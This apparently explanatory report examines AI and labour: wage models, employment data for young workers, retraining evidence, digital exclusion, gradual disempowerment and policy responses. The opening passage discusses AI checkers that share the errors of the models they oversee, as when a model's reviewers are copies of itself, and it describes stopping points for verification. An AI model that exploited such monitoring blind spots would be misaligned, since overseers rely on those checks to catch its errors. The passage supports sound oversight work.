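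AI models often make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025 and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. An overseer who buys the best available checker may therefore get one that fails in the same places as the system it checks. Bun's reviewers were copies of the model that wrote the code, so they were barely independent of it.

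The regress can stop at something a person can verify. A proof checker is a good stopping point because it can be a small program that experts have examined line by line, and it works the same way whoever wrote the proof. People can also test an assistant they don't understand by planting errors for it to catch, as in security screening. These tests don't cover errors nobody thought to plant, so a person still has to judge which tests are worth running.

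### Consent, pressure and unequal access

Drugs, sensors and implants all act on the worker's body, so an employer can't easily treat them like ordinary equipment. Volunteers in the Dutch air force trial could refuse, but a pilot on a mission has less freedom to do so. In 2002 two US pilots who had taken dextroamphetamine mistakenly bombed Canadian soldiers in Afghanistan, killing four. Their lawyers blamed the drug, and the Air Force denied that it had played a part. Taking the drug was officially voluntary, but under the consent form, commanders could declare pilots unfit to fly the mission if they refused it when it seemed necessary.

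Civilian employers could apply the same kind of pressure without orders, by giving the best shifts to people who accept a drug or a sensor. This pressure would also be unfair in a way that better training is not, because modafinil reliably helps some people more than others, and those who gain least would still risk headaches and palpitations.

快科技 reports concerns about the safety of long-term implants, brain privacy, and a widening gap between social classes. Sensors already raise privacy problems because a device that detects fatigue for safety also gives the employer a record of who was tired. Implants could reveal much more. Jiang notes that they may pick up emotions, or words a person has decided not to say, and argues that such signals should count as the person's own expression only if the person confirms them. But an employer who only wanted to predict a worker's behavior would not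 need that confirmation.

Implants could put workers at a disadvantage whoever pays for them. If workers have to pay, the well-off will get the jobs that require an implant. If employers pay, workers will depend on a company for a device inside their heads, and may need surgery when they leave. Retinal implants show the risk of that dependence. Zheng and Meister report that the main manufacturers went out of business, and their patients still have the abandoned hardware in their eyes.

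## Whether displaced workers find other paid work

Waymo ran a fleet of 3,000 robotaxis with about 70 remote agents, plus the people who clean, charge and repair the cars. The same number of ordinary taxis would need 3,000 drivers on duty. Supervising machines therefore cannot provide jobs for most of the people the machines replace. Those workers will need other jobs, and economists disagree about whether there will be enough at decent pay.

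### The task model

Economists often study this question by breaking production into tasks. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) uses the example of a shirt, which involves designing it, spinning yarn, weaving cloth, dyeing, shipping and selling. Automation lets machines take over some of these tasks from people.

Automation has two opposing effects on the demand for labour. Machines take over tasks that people did (the displacement effect). But production also becomes cheaper, so the economy can produce more and needs more people for the remaining tasks (the productivity effect). Technology can also create tasks that people do better than machines, as computers created work for programmers and security analysts. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect.

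They add up the effects with a simple identity:

Wage bill = value added × labour share

The wage bill is everything employers pay for labour. Value added is what an industry's output is worth after subtracting the materials and services it bought, and the labour share is the part of that value which goes to workers. Here is an invented industry:

| Case | Value added | Labour share | Wage bill |
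|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | $100 million | 60% | $60 million |
| Automation with a small productivity gain | $105 million | 50% | $52.5 million |
| Automation with a large productivity gain | $130 million | 50% | $65 million |
| Small productivity gain, plus new tasks for people | $110 million | 58% | $63.8 million |

If an industry's value added is $100 million and automation cuts the labour share from 60% to 50%, value added has to reach $120 million for the total wage bill to return to $60 million. The machines that harm workers most are therefore those only slightly better than the low-paid workers they replace, because they displace people without making the industry much more productive. Even if value added rises past $120 million, workers' total pay grows more slowly than output. This calculation doesn't show whether a smaller wage bill means lower pay or fewer jobs.

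### The case that new work will appear

New work has appeared after every earlier wave of automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that about half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2015 came in occupations where job titles or tasks had changed. According to MIT, 18% of US workers between 2011 and 2023 held jobs introduced since 1970.

But new tasks do not always appear fast enough. Acemoglu and Restrepo also found that in the three decades before their 2019 paper, US automation displaced labour faster than it had previously, while new tasks appeared more slowly. New work also tends to go to people other than those displaced. The Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work* (2026), which summarises research by David Autor and colleagues, reports that people in new work are younger and more educated. A 58-year-old bookkeeper whose job disappears is therefore less likely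 to get a new kind of job than a younger, more educated worker. People in new work also earn extra because few others have their skills, but that premium shrinks as more people learn them.

Autor (2024), in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, is more hopeful about less-trained people. Computers made information easy to get, but an elite of experts, such as doctors, kept making the high-stakes decisions. Autor thinks AI support could enable people with some relevant knowledge to make more of those decisions. A nurse might then treat patients who now have to wait for a doctor.

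This depends on the person improving the machine's judgement, as people did when identifying birds but not when spotting fake hotel reviews. If an AI diagnoses better alone than with a nurse's help, a clinic will still need the nurse to examine and care for patients, but it has little reason to pay more for the nurse's diagnoses.

Verifying what machines produce could be another source of demand for people. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of having people do this, rather than the cost of automation, will hold back growth. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do all the work people can do. Verification jobs would suit people who can already do the task well, and they become scarcer if nobody hires beginners.

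### The case that machines will cap wages

Suppose that a machine can do an accountant's work for $5 an hour. No firm has a financial reason to pay an accountant more than that. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, applies this reasoning to a whole economy in which AI can do every kind of work if it has enough computing power. In the long run,

Wage = value of a unit of computing × units needed to replace the worker

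Restrepo expects machines to take over all "bottleneck" work, which the economy needs to keep growing, such as producing energy and advancing science. People may keep some "supplementary" work, such as hospitality or live performance, but the cap on wages applies there too, because firms would automate the work if wages rose above the cost of the machine.

Workers' share of income would then shrink towards zero as computing grew. If all human work is worth 100 units of computing and machines supply another 100, workers receive half of all income. If machines supply 9,900, workers receive 1%, though they earn the same amount as before.

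Restrepo nevertheless concludes that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so they would not accept less. This argument assumes that they could still get the land, energy and other resources they needed. Restrepo acknowledges that it fails if they have to compete with the AI economy for scarce resources.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) reaches the seemingly opposite conclusion that wages collapse when machines can do everything. The table applies the paper's formula to an economy with ten times as much capital as labour and no further investment, assuming that one task is a fairly poor substitute for another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5). Output and wages without automation are both set to 1.

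| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 |

At first, wages rise because people concentrate on the tasks machines cannot do, and those tasks become more valuable as machines produce more of everything else. Once about 70% of tasks are automated, wages start to fall because too many people are competing for the tasks that remain. With full automation, wages are back where they were without any machines, although output is 11 times higher.

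The two papers' conclusions are therefore more compatible than they look. Restrepo compares wages under AGI with those in an economy without computing, while Korinek and Suh measure the collapse in wages from their peak. Wages could end up no lower than in an economy without computing and still be far below what people earned a few years earlier. Restrepo also expects sudden losses for some workers if firms have plenty of computing power and can automate each task as soon as somebody works out how.

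Investment can postpone or prevent the fall in wages, because more capital makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Korinek and Suh find that wages can rise forever if enough hard tasks remain. In another of their scenarios, AI automates many jobs quickly but leaves a long tail of harder ones, and wages collapse and later recover. A society could also reserve some jobs, such as priest and judge, for people even if machines could do them.

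The main disagreement is over whether people will always have enough tasks that machines cannot do, or that society will not let them do. Past experience is good evidence about machines that do some of what people do, as every machine so far has, but it cannot settle this question. Korinek and Suh point out that new jobs combine small tasks that people could already do. Writing prompts for an AI, for example, means deciding what you want, drafting a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. A machine that can do all the small tasks can also do any new job made from them.

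### Young workers in exposed jobs

Recent employment data can show whether people are losing work to current AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from the US payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees each month from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could do or help with.

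The study found no widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group.

Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), compared with 15% lower in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap.

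Employment of young people in exposed jobs fell because employers hired fewer of them. Those already in these jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before. Base pay hardly differed between more and less exposed jobs, though the records leave out bonuses and shares.

These figures suggest that growth in less exposed jobs made up for roughly two-thirds of the fall in young people's employment in exposed jobs. Exposed jobs made up about 57% of the age group's employment in November 2022, so an 11% fall in those jobs cut the group's total employment by about 6%. Growth in less exposed jobs added back about 4%, leaving the total about 2% lower. The records do not show whether the people who missed out on exposed jobs were the ones who took the other jobs, or whether they were happy with them.

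The effect of AI on employment also seems to depend on how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on conversations with Anthropic's model Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks to the AI from those where they mostly work with it. Young people's employment fell where AI did the tasks. Where AI mainly assisted, employment was flat or rising, and workers over 40 had the clearest gains. This fits Autor's idea that AI can make expertise more valuable, but so far the benefit has gone to people who already had experience.

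### Timing and cause

ChatGPT appeared eight months after US interest rates began to rise, while technology companies were ending a pandemic hiring boom. Any of these changes could have reduced hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused the decline.

The paper tested several other explanations by adjusting for differences between occupations. The table compares employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, using firms with records back to 2018. The margins are 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the paper's standard errors.

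| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth (percentage points) | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | ±7.1 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | ±8.0 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | ±9.0 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 | ±10.4 |
| All three | −8.0 | ±11.2 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, although the measure of sensitivity to them comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods. Education explains about half of the gap, and after adjusting for it the data are compatible with no gap. But this adjustment may remove part of AI's effect, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks and could therefore reduce demand for new graduates.

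Researchers still disagree about how much remote work explains the link between AI exposure and employment. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as possible with payroll data, and the link remained. The results may differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements instead of payroll data.

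The pandemic boom explains part of the change. Exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss reversed the boom, but the other 17 came after late 2022, when a return to normal should already have been complete.

Census Bureau figures are a reason to doubt that AI caused the early part of that decline. Only about 4% of US businesses told the bureau in September 2023 that they used AI to produce goods or services, and about 5% did in February 2024. The survey counts a small shop the same as a large employer, so it understates how many people worked for firms that used AI. Employers could also have stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon. Even so, AI explains the gap's growth in 2025 and 2026 more convincingly than it explains the gap's beginning.

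The gap may also be smaller nationally. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13.2 percentage points in the payroll sample but 2.2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the margin of error for the 2.2-point estimate included zero. The payroll sample overrepresents large firms and people in exposed occupations. AI is probably responsible for some of the decline in hiring of young people, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

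### The missing white-collar jobs

The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that promotes training for an AI economy, published a broader estimate in November 2026. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million (4.5%) fewer than the roughly 33.4 million it would have had if the 2005 to 2019 growth trend had continued. According to the report, the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place".

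White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The larger figure of 1.5 million assumes that the earlier 14-year trend would have continued, but we can't tell from that trend what would have happened after a pandemic. The researchers accept that higher interest rates and the end of pandemic-era hiring may also have contributed to the decline.

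They also found that, in the year to June 2026, the share of job advertisements for entry-level posts was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use a lot of AI, but hardly changed in the economy as a whole. This agrees with the payroll study about who is affected, but both studies compare industries or occupations that differ in many ways besides AI.

People who are never hired are easy to overlook because there is no layoff to announce. They also may not qualify for help meant for workers who lost a job.

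### What retraining achieves

Governments usually respond to job losses by offering to retrain people, with mixed results. In a large trial that began in 2011, researchers led by Kenneth Fortson randomly assigned US jobseekers to different levels of help from public employment agencies. One-to-one help from staff raised people's earnings, but also offering them money for training did not measurably raise earnings further over the next 30 months. Many people who were not offered the money found training elsewhere, which would have made any benefit harder to detect.

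Retraining did better in a study focused on AI. In *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) compared people who received federally funded training in the United States from 2012 to 2024 with similar people who had asked for help but received only job-search assistance. The most common exposed occupations among the trainees were customer service representative, cashier and office clerk (Harvard Gazette, 2025).

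For workers from occupations exposed to AI, training raised earnings by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and $3,000 a quarter by 2022–2024. Most of the improvement came from moving into less exposed work, and a smaller part came from programmes that taught skills for working with AI. In the August 2025 version of the paper, exposed workers who trained for AI-intensive jobs gained 29% less than those who chose more general training.

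Training may not account for all of the extra $12,000 a year, a large sum for a cashier, because Hyman and colleagues could not assign people to training at random. Those who signed up may have been more determined or had more savings to live on. The "exposed" workers had held jobs in which AI could do much of the work, but most had probably lost those jobs for other reasons.

The August 2025 version attributes the gains to the years when labour markets were tightest, and suggests that a training certificate counts for more when firms have to look beyond their usual recruits. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that hiring rates have fallen since 2022 for every age group, so a cashier who retrains in 2026 may gain less than one who retrained in 2022.

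Sector programmes have the best evidence from randomised trials. These programmes work with employers in one industry, such as health care or information technology, and train people for jobs those employers need to fill. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed several trials and found that trainees' earnings rose by anywhere from just over a tenth to a third or more, mainly because trainees moved into better-paid industries and occupations. However, the programmes screened out many applicants, and one of the most successful, Year Up, accepted only people aged 18 to 24. The trials therefore provide little evidence about whether such programmes would help a 55-year-old who has worked in the same office for 30 years.

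A trial can also make training look better than it is for the economy as a whole. If a trainee gets a job that another applicant would otherwise have had, the trial counts the trainee's gain but not the other applicant's loss. Bruno Crépon and colleagues measured this effect in France by varying how many young jobseekers in each town got help finding work. Those who got help did better, but partly at the expense of others, especially where jobs were scarce. Training by itself creates few jobs unless employers have vacancies they cannot fill.

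For that reason, some economists would focus first on the number of jobs. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents, wants the government to aim for full employment rather than rely on cash payments. Sperling would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. These fields are sensible choices because they have unmet needs and much of the work is hard to automate. If machines can eventually do that work too, a government could still choose to pay people for it, but would have to justify the extra cost.

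### Who can move

Many of the people most exposed to AI are well placed to change jobs. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* rates 300 US occupations on how well their workers could cope with losing a job. Of the 34.7 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 23.9 million have an above-average capacity to adapt. Another 3.3 million, or 2.5% of the workforce studied, are highly exposed and poorly placed to change jobs. These ratings describe occupations, so they miss differences between workers in the same occupation, such as their savings or a spouse's income.

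Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic about workers' moves to new jobs in *Workforce in motion*, a forecast from the consultancy McKinsey. They expect the US economy to create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, but estimate that about 11 million workers (range 6 million to 16 million) in declining occupations may have to change to new ones. More than 70% of the declining employment is in the lowest-paid 40% of jobs, while about 60% of the growth is in the highest-paid 40%. Only about one worker in seven could move with little or no retraining.

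Qualifications are a large part of the problem, since roughly 85% of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate. A 25-year-old has 40 years of work in which to earn back the cost of getting one, but a 60-year-old has only a few, so retraining may be a poor investment at that age even if the course is excellent.

Experience protects some workers more than others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that in occupations where most people have degrees, employment trends differed little between jobs more and less exposed to AI. In occupations where fewer than 30% have degrees, employment fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed among workers up to age 30. People without degrees may therefore remain vulnerable for longer.

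Displaced workers may also lose the usual route to better-paid work. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Heck described "gateway" jobs, such as secretary, bookkeeper and customer service representative, which lead from low-paid to better-paid work. Five of the ten largest occupations with high exposure to AI are gateway jobs, and US government forecasters expect demand for all five to decline. Heck also warned that AI may change what people learn in the gateway jobs that remain. A clerk who only forwards an AI's replies to customers will have fewer skills to offer the next employer than one who learned to deal with customers in person.

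## What happens to people who cannot take part in an automated economy

An automated economy can exclude people as workers, as users of its services and as citizens. A cashier who loses a job to a machine may still bank by phone without difficulty. A retired engineer with a good pension doesn't need a job, but may be unable to see a doctor if the surgery takes bookings only through an app. Both can vote, though some writers expect votes to count for less once states no longer need people's work. Retraining might help the cashier find work, but the engineer needs another way to book, such as a telephone line.

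### People who cannot use the services

Estimates of how many people in the UK are offline range from 1.6 million to 2.8 million. The lowest, from the UK Government's *Digital Inclusion Action Plan*, counts people with no internet connection. The highest comes from research for the communications regulator Ofcom. DIGIT reports this estimate as 5% of people, down from 13% before the pandemic. Good Things Foundation's *Digital Nation 2026* (2026) puts the number at 2.2 million, of whom two-thirds are 65 or over and nearly half are in ill health.

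Many people who are online still struggle. According to the same charity, 8 million adults lack basic digital skills, and 1.6 million cannot get the services they need online. Age UK (2026) classes only 1.6 million over-65s in England as digitally included, 1.4 million as excluded, and 7.9 million as in between.

This problem will not disappear with the generation that grew up without the internet. Age UK's *Digital Done Right* (2026) points out that using a device requires memory for passwords and dexterity for touchscreens, and people can lose both as they age. Someone who banks easily on a smartphone at 60 may therefore be unable to at 85.

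Banking is a well-documented case. UK banks have closed about 15,000 branches since the 1980s. The Independent Review's *Access to Banking Services*, a report for the government published in October 2026, found that more than 3 million adults regularly rely on banking in person. It cites estimates that about 40% of consumers have been unable to reach a local in-person service since the cuts, and that nearly one in five of those could not do the banking they needed. If both estimates are right, the closures left up to 8% of consumers unable to complete a banking task. The review warns that such figures are uncertain, partly because friends and relatives informally bank for people who can't.

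Automated identity checks can also exclude people. About 850 million people had no official identification, according to the World Bank's 2021 data. In the Indian state of Jharkhand, Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar ran a randomised trial of fingerprint checks for subsidised food, in a programme with 15 million beneficiaries. The checks alone did not reduce theft from the programme, and they caused people who had not previously registered an ID to receive 10% less food.

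### People who gain access

The same technology can help people do things they could not do alone. In 2017, about 25.5 million Americans had a disability that made travel outside the home difficult, and 3.6 million of them did not leave home at all, according to the US Bureau of Transportation Statistics. Someone who cannot see the road can travel alone in a robotaxi, but not in a Level 2 car, which a driver must supervise.

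Corey Harper and colleagues estimated in 2016 that self-driving cars could increase the distance Americans travel by car by up to 14% if non-drivers, older people and people with medical conditions travelled as much as others. This is an upper limit because it assumes that driving is the only thing limiting their travel. Mustapha Harb and colleagues imitated owning a self-driving car by giving 13 people in the San Francisco area a chauffeur for a week. Their cars travelled 83% farther and made more long trips and evening trips. The sample was tiny, and some of the extra distance came from errands the chauffeurs ran without the owners, but the result suggests that people would travel more if they had self-driving cars.

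A driverless car may leave out some of the people who need it most. A person who uses a heavy powered wheelchair needs a ramp and a way to secure the chair, and a frail passenger may have relied on a taxi driver's arm to reach the door. Anyone who has to order the car through an app also needs a phone and the skill to use it.

AI assistants can help with reading and paperwork. The app Be My Eyes describes what a blind person's phone camera sees. Microsoft tried the app's AI on a helpline for disabled customers in 2023. The companies reported that about one in ten callers went on to ask for a person, and that calls took about 4 minutes instead of 12. In a 2025 trial by Google researchers, 4,563 people answered questions about difficult texts. Those who read a version simplified by a language model scored 3.9 percentage points higher than those who read the originals, and 14.6 points higher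 on medical research papers. The participants were ordinary readers, so people who struggle to read might gain more or less.

A person who cannot read a form is also less able to notice when an AI assistant has misread it. In 2024 the news organisation The Markup found that New York City's official chatbot was wrongly telling landlords they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers. An AI assistant is therefore a better substitute for a confusing website than for a human adviser who can be held to account.

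### Countries that compete on cheap labour

AI could affect a smaller share of jobs in poorer countries, but those countries are also less able to benefit from it. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated in 2024 that AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies, 40% in emerging ones and 26% in low-income countries. In 2025, the International Labour Organization (ILO) estimated the share for generative AI alone at 34% in high-income countries and 11% in low-income ones. Both estimates include jobs that AI might improve.

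The IMF rates countries' readiness for AI by their digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation, and rich countries score much higher. In a 2025 working paper, its economists estimated that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. A study by the ILO and World Bank found that in Latin America, nearly half of the workers whose jobs AI could improve lacked the digital access to use it.

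Cheap labour has helped many poor countries to industrialise, and machines could remove that advantage. Suppose a shirt takes half an hour to sew. The labour costs $1 where wages are $2 an hour and $10 where they are $20, so a firm will pay $1 to ship the shirt from the low-wage country. If a machine can sew it for $1.50 anywhere, the firm will save money by making it near its customers.

The evidence on how industrial robots in rich countries affect poorer ones is mixed. Marius Faber found that robots in US factories reduced employment in the parts of Mexico that exported competing goods. But Erhan Artuc and colleagues found that rich countries that adopted robots imported more from poorer countries, because their industries grew and needed more parts and materials.

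The automation of office work is a newer concern. About 1.8 million people in the Philippines worked in call centres and similar outsourced jobs in 2024, by the industry's own count. Automation has also created jobs there, but Waymo's remote assistance needs only about 35 people in the country at any one time.

### The argument that people lose political influence

In *Homo Deus* (2016), the historian Yuval Noah Harari warned of a "useless class" with no economic or military value. Harari argued that states gave ordinary people schools, health care and votes in an age when they needed them as workers and soldiers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, have since developed the argument. Its premises are roughly these:

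1. Machines become better or cheaper than people at nearly all work, including the work of soldiers and officials.
2. States and companies have treated people well largely because they depended on them for labour, taxes and military service.
3. When that dependence ends, so does much of the incentive to pay for people's education, health and political rights.
4. People then have little power to object, because nobody needs to settle a strike by workers who have no work, and automated police do not refuse orders.
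5. Competition punishes any company or state that holds back.

David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, put the second premise this way in an interview with Robert Wiblin: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed."

Economists disagree about the first premise, as they do about wages. The second has some historical support. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviewed research on why elites gave up power and found that mass armies and the need for educated workers both contributed. Many European countries extended the vote around the time of major wars. Both reasons would weaken if machines did the work of soldiers and educated workers.

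Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause, which would make the loss of that threat less serious. But the review concentrated on reforms led by those in power and left out revolutions. It also relied on the weak link between gun ownership and democracy, and gun ownership is a poor measure of how much a government fears revolt. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that English constituencies near the riots of 1830–31 were more likely to elect supporters of the 1832 electoral reform.

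People can be needed and still lack influence. Migrants do most of the work in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates but have almost no political power there.

### Oil states and pensioners

States that depend on oil already get much of their revenue without their citizens' labour. Drago and Laine think AI could have the same effect, and they suggest tracking where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

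Some oil states have treated their people much better than others with similar resource income. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had an autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose comparison Drago and Laine quote, think rulers such as Oman's built welfare states because they faced a serious threat of revolt. On that account, rulers would lose this reason to provide welfare if AI let them suppress any revolt.

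Norway was a stable democracy with little corruption before it found oil, and it stayed one. Drago and Laine cite a study in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Political scientists also dispute whether oil harms democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no such effect, while Michael Ross and others found that oil has harmed democracy since the 1970s. The comparison with oil therefore supports a warning for countries with weak institutions better than a prediction about every country.

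Pensioners are a more encouraging case. Most do no paid work, yet politicians compete for their votes. About three-quarters of US citizens aged 65 and over voted in 2024, compared with just under half of those aged 18 to 24. The UK froze most working-age benefits for four years from 2016 but raised the basic state pension by 11% between 2015–16 and 2019–20.

That contrast suggests that votes can protect people who do not work, but voters may be less generous to people of working age. Pensioners have usually worked for decades, and younger voters expect to draw pensions themselves. The money still comes largely from people with jobs, and no country has tested whether this support would survive if nearly everyone stopped working.

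### Who would still hold power

The published replies mostly dispute how far the loss of influence would go. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson points out that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. These owners could use truthful AI advisers to protect their interests, and the few leaders of the main states and AI companies could agree not to compete in ways that would remove them from power. Davidson therefore thinks a small elite gaining control is much more likely than humanity as a whole losing it. This is a good objection to the claim that everyone would lose power, but most of what people without capital have to fear could still happen.

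Matthew Barnett, replying to Kulveit, notes that the aristocracy lost influence in the industrial revolution and few people regard that as a disaster. But aristocrats lost influence mainly to other people, and many kept their land. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks the scenario leaves out resistance, because people who see their position slipping would organise and could slow or reverse the trend. This seems likely, though strikes are most effective while employers still need the strikers.

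Leicht takes a middle position in *AI & Jobs*, arguing that existing laws and habits would protect people for some time after full automation but then erode. Leicht's reason is that voters support welfare partly because they think they might need it themselves, and the owners of the machines would not expect to need it. Leicht cites the recent US cuts to foreign aid as evidence that even cheap and useful spending is vulnerable when its recipients have no leverage. If that is right, good years after automation would not show that the problem had gone away.

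Brookings' *AI's economic peril to democracy* recommends strengthening workers' position while employers still need them, through unions, a say over new technology, and taxes that do not favour machines over staff.

### Cash payments

Regular cash payments can replace lost income, and several trials have tested whether people who receive them stop working. In the largest US trial, run by OpenResearch, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, while a comparison group of 2,000 received $50. According to results published in 2024, recipients were 2 percentage points less likely than the comparison group to be in the labour force and worked about 1.3 hours less a week. They used the extra time mostly for leisure. Their income excluding the payments was about $1,500 a year lower than the comparison group's, but with the payments they were still nearly $10,000 a year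 better off. Their stress and mental health improved in the first year, but this did not last.

In Finland, 2,000 unemployed people received €560 a month for two years whether or not they found work. In the second year they worked about six days more than other unemployed people, but the benefit rules changed at the same time, so the cause is uncertain. They also reported being more satisfied with their lives. In Kenya, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues found that payments of about 75 US cents a day, promised for 12 years, did not reduce the total amount of work. Many recipients left wage work to run small businesses.

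These results are evidence against the fear that people would stop working, but they come from economies where work was available. Giving every US adult $1,000 a month would also cost about $3.2 trillion a year, roughly three-fifths of federal revenue in 2025. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) found that a state that funded a basic income with a 15% income tax fell into growing debt, and that taxes on wealth reduced inequality while taxes on income and other flows did not. The simulation assumes full employment, so it is a weak guide to a world without jobs.

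Cash payments may not restore people's status or influence. *What is Work For?* (2026) cites research in which welfare payments did not stop workers displaced by technology from turning to populist parties. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who live on state payments depend on the goodwill of a state that no longer needs their taxes.

### Shared ownership

If income shifts from wages to capital, people could own some of the capital. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) gives Norway's oil fund as a model. The fund is worth more than $300,000 per Norwegian. Norway's rule is to spend roughly 3% of it each year, which provides about $9,000 per person for public services and other spending.

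Since 1982, Alaska's oil fund has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend, typically between $1,000 and $2,000. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend had no effect on the share of Alaskans who work, while the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points.

Public ownership gives people a claim on the profits, but politicians can still change the terms. In 2016 Alaska's governor cut that year's dividend to residents by about half to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Shares in people's own names would be harder to take away, though people in need might sell them.

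### Guaranteed jobs

A guaranteed job offers income along with companionship, a routine and a sense of purpose. After the factory in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930, researchers found that the unemployed became listless and borrowed fewer library books, although they had more time to read.

Ninety years later, the same municipality offered a job to everyone who had been out of work for at least a year. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner randomly assigned 62 people to start earlier or later. Those who had started were better off financially and reported more social contact, higher status and more structure in their days, but their physical health had not changed. Long-term unemployment in the municipality fell sharply, with no sign that other workers lost jobs.

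Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues compared paid work with cash alone among 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. Some were paid to do simple work and some received the same amount without working. The workers' psychological well-being improved much more, and 66% were willing to keep working for a time without pay. Refugees have few other ways to fill their days, so people with more choices might value such a job less.

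Leicht points out that a job a government creates to keep someone occupied provides no bargaining power, because nobody would miss the work. Jobs in care or teaching would provide some bargaining power for as long as people want a human to do them.

### A right to deal with a person

People who cannot use an online service need another way to get it. EU countries have until December 24, 2026, to offer their citizens a digital identity wallet. Prajapati (2026), in *The EU is digital by default, but human by right*, wants a legal right to a human alternative for every public service that goes online. Prajapati argues that this right would help people who lack digital skills, and everyone else when the system fails.

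The UK has so far promised less. The UK Government's *One Year On Progress Report* commits the government to simple online services "with offline options too", but not to a general right to those options. The banking review goes further and recommends a law requiring the larger banks to provide reasonable access to in-person services. It also recommends pilots in 2027, which could supply the trial evidence this remedy lacks. The review acknowledges that customers, including those who never visit a branch, will pay for the branches.

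Better websites and training would reduce the number of people who need help at a counter, and would cost less per person helped, but they would not help someone whose memory is failing. Counter staff also need the authority to solve the problem, which some advisers in Poland's job centres lacked.
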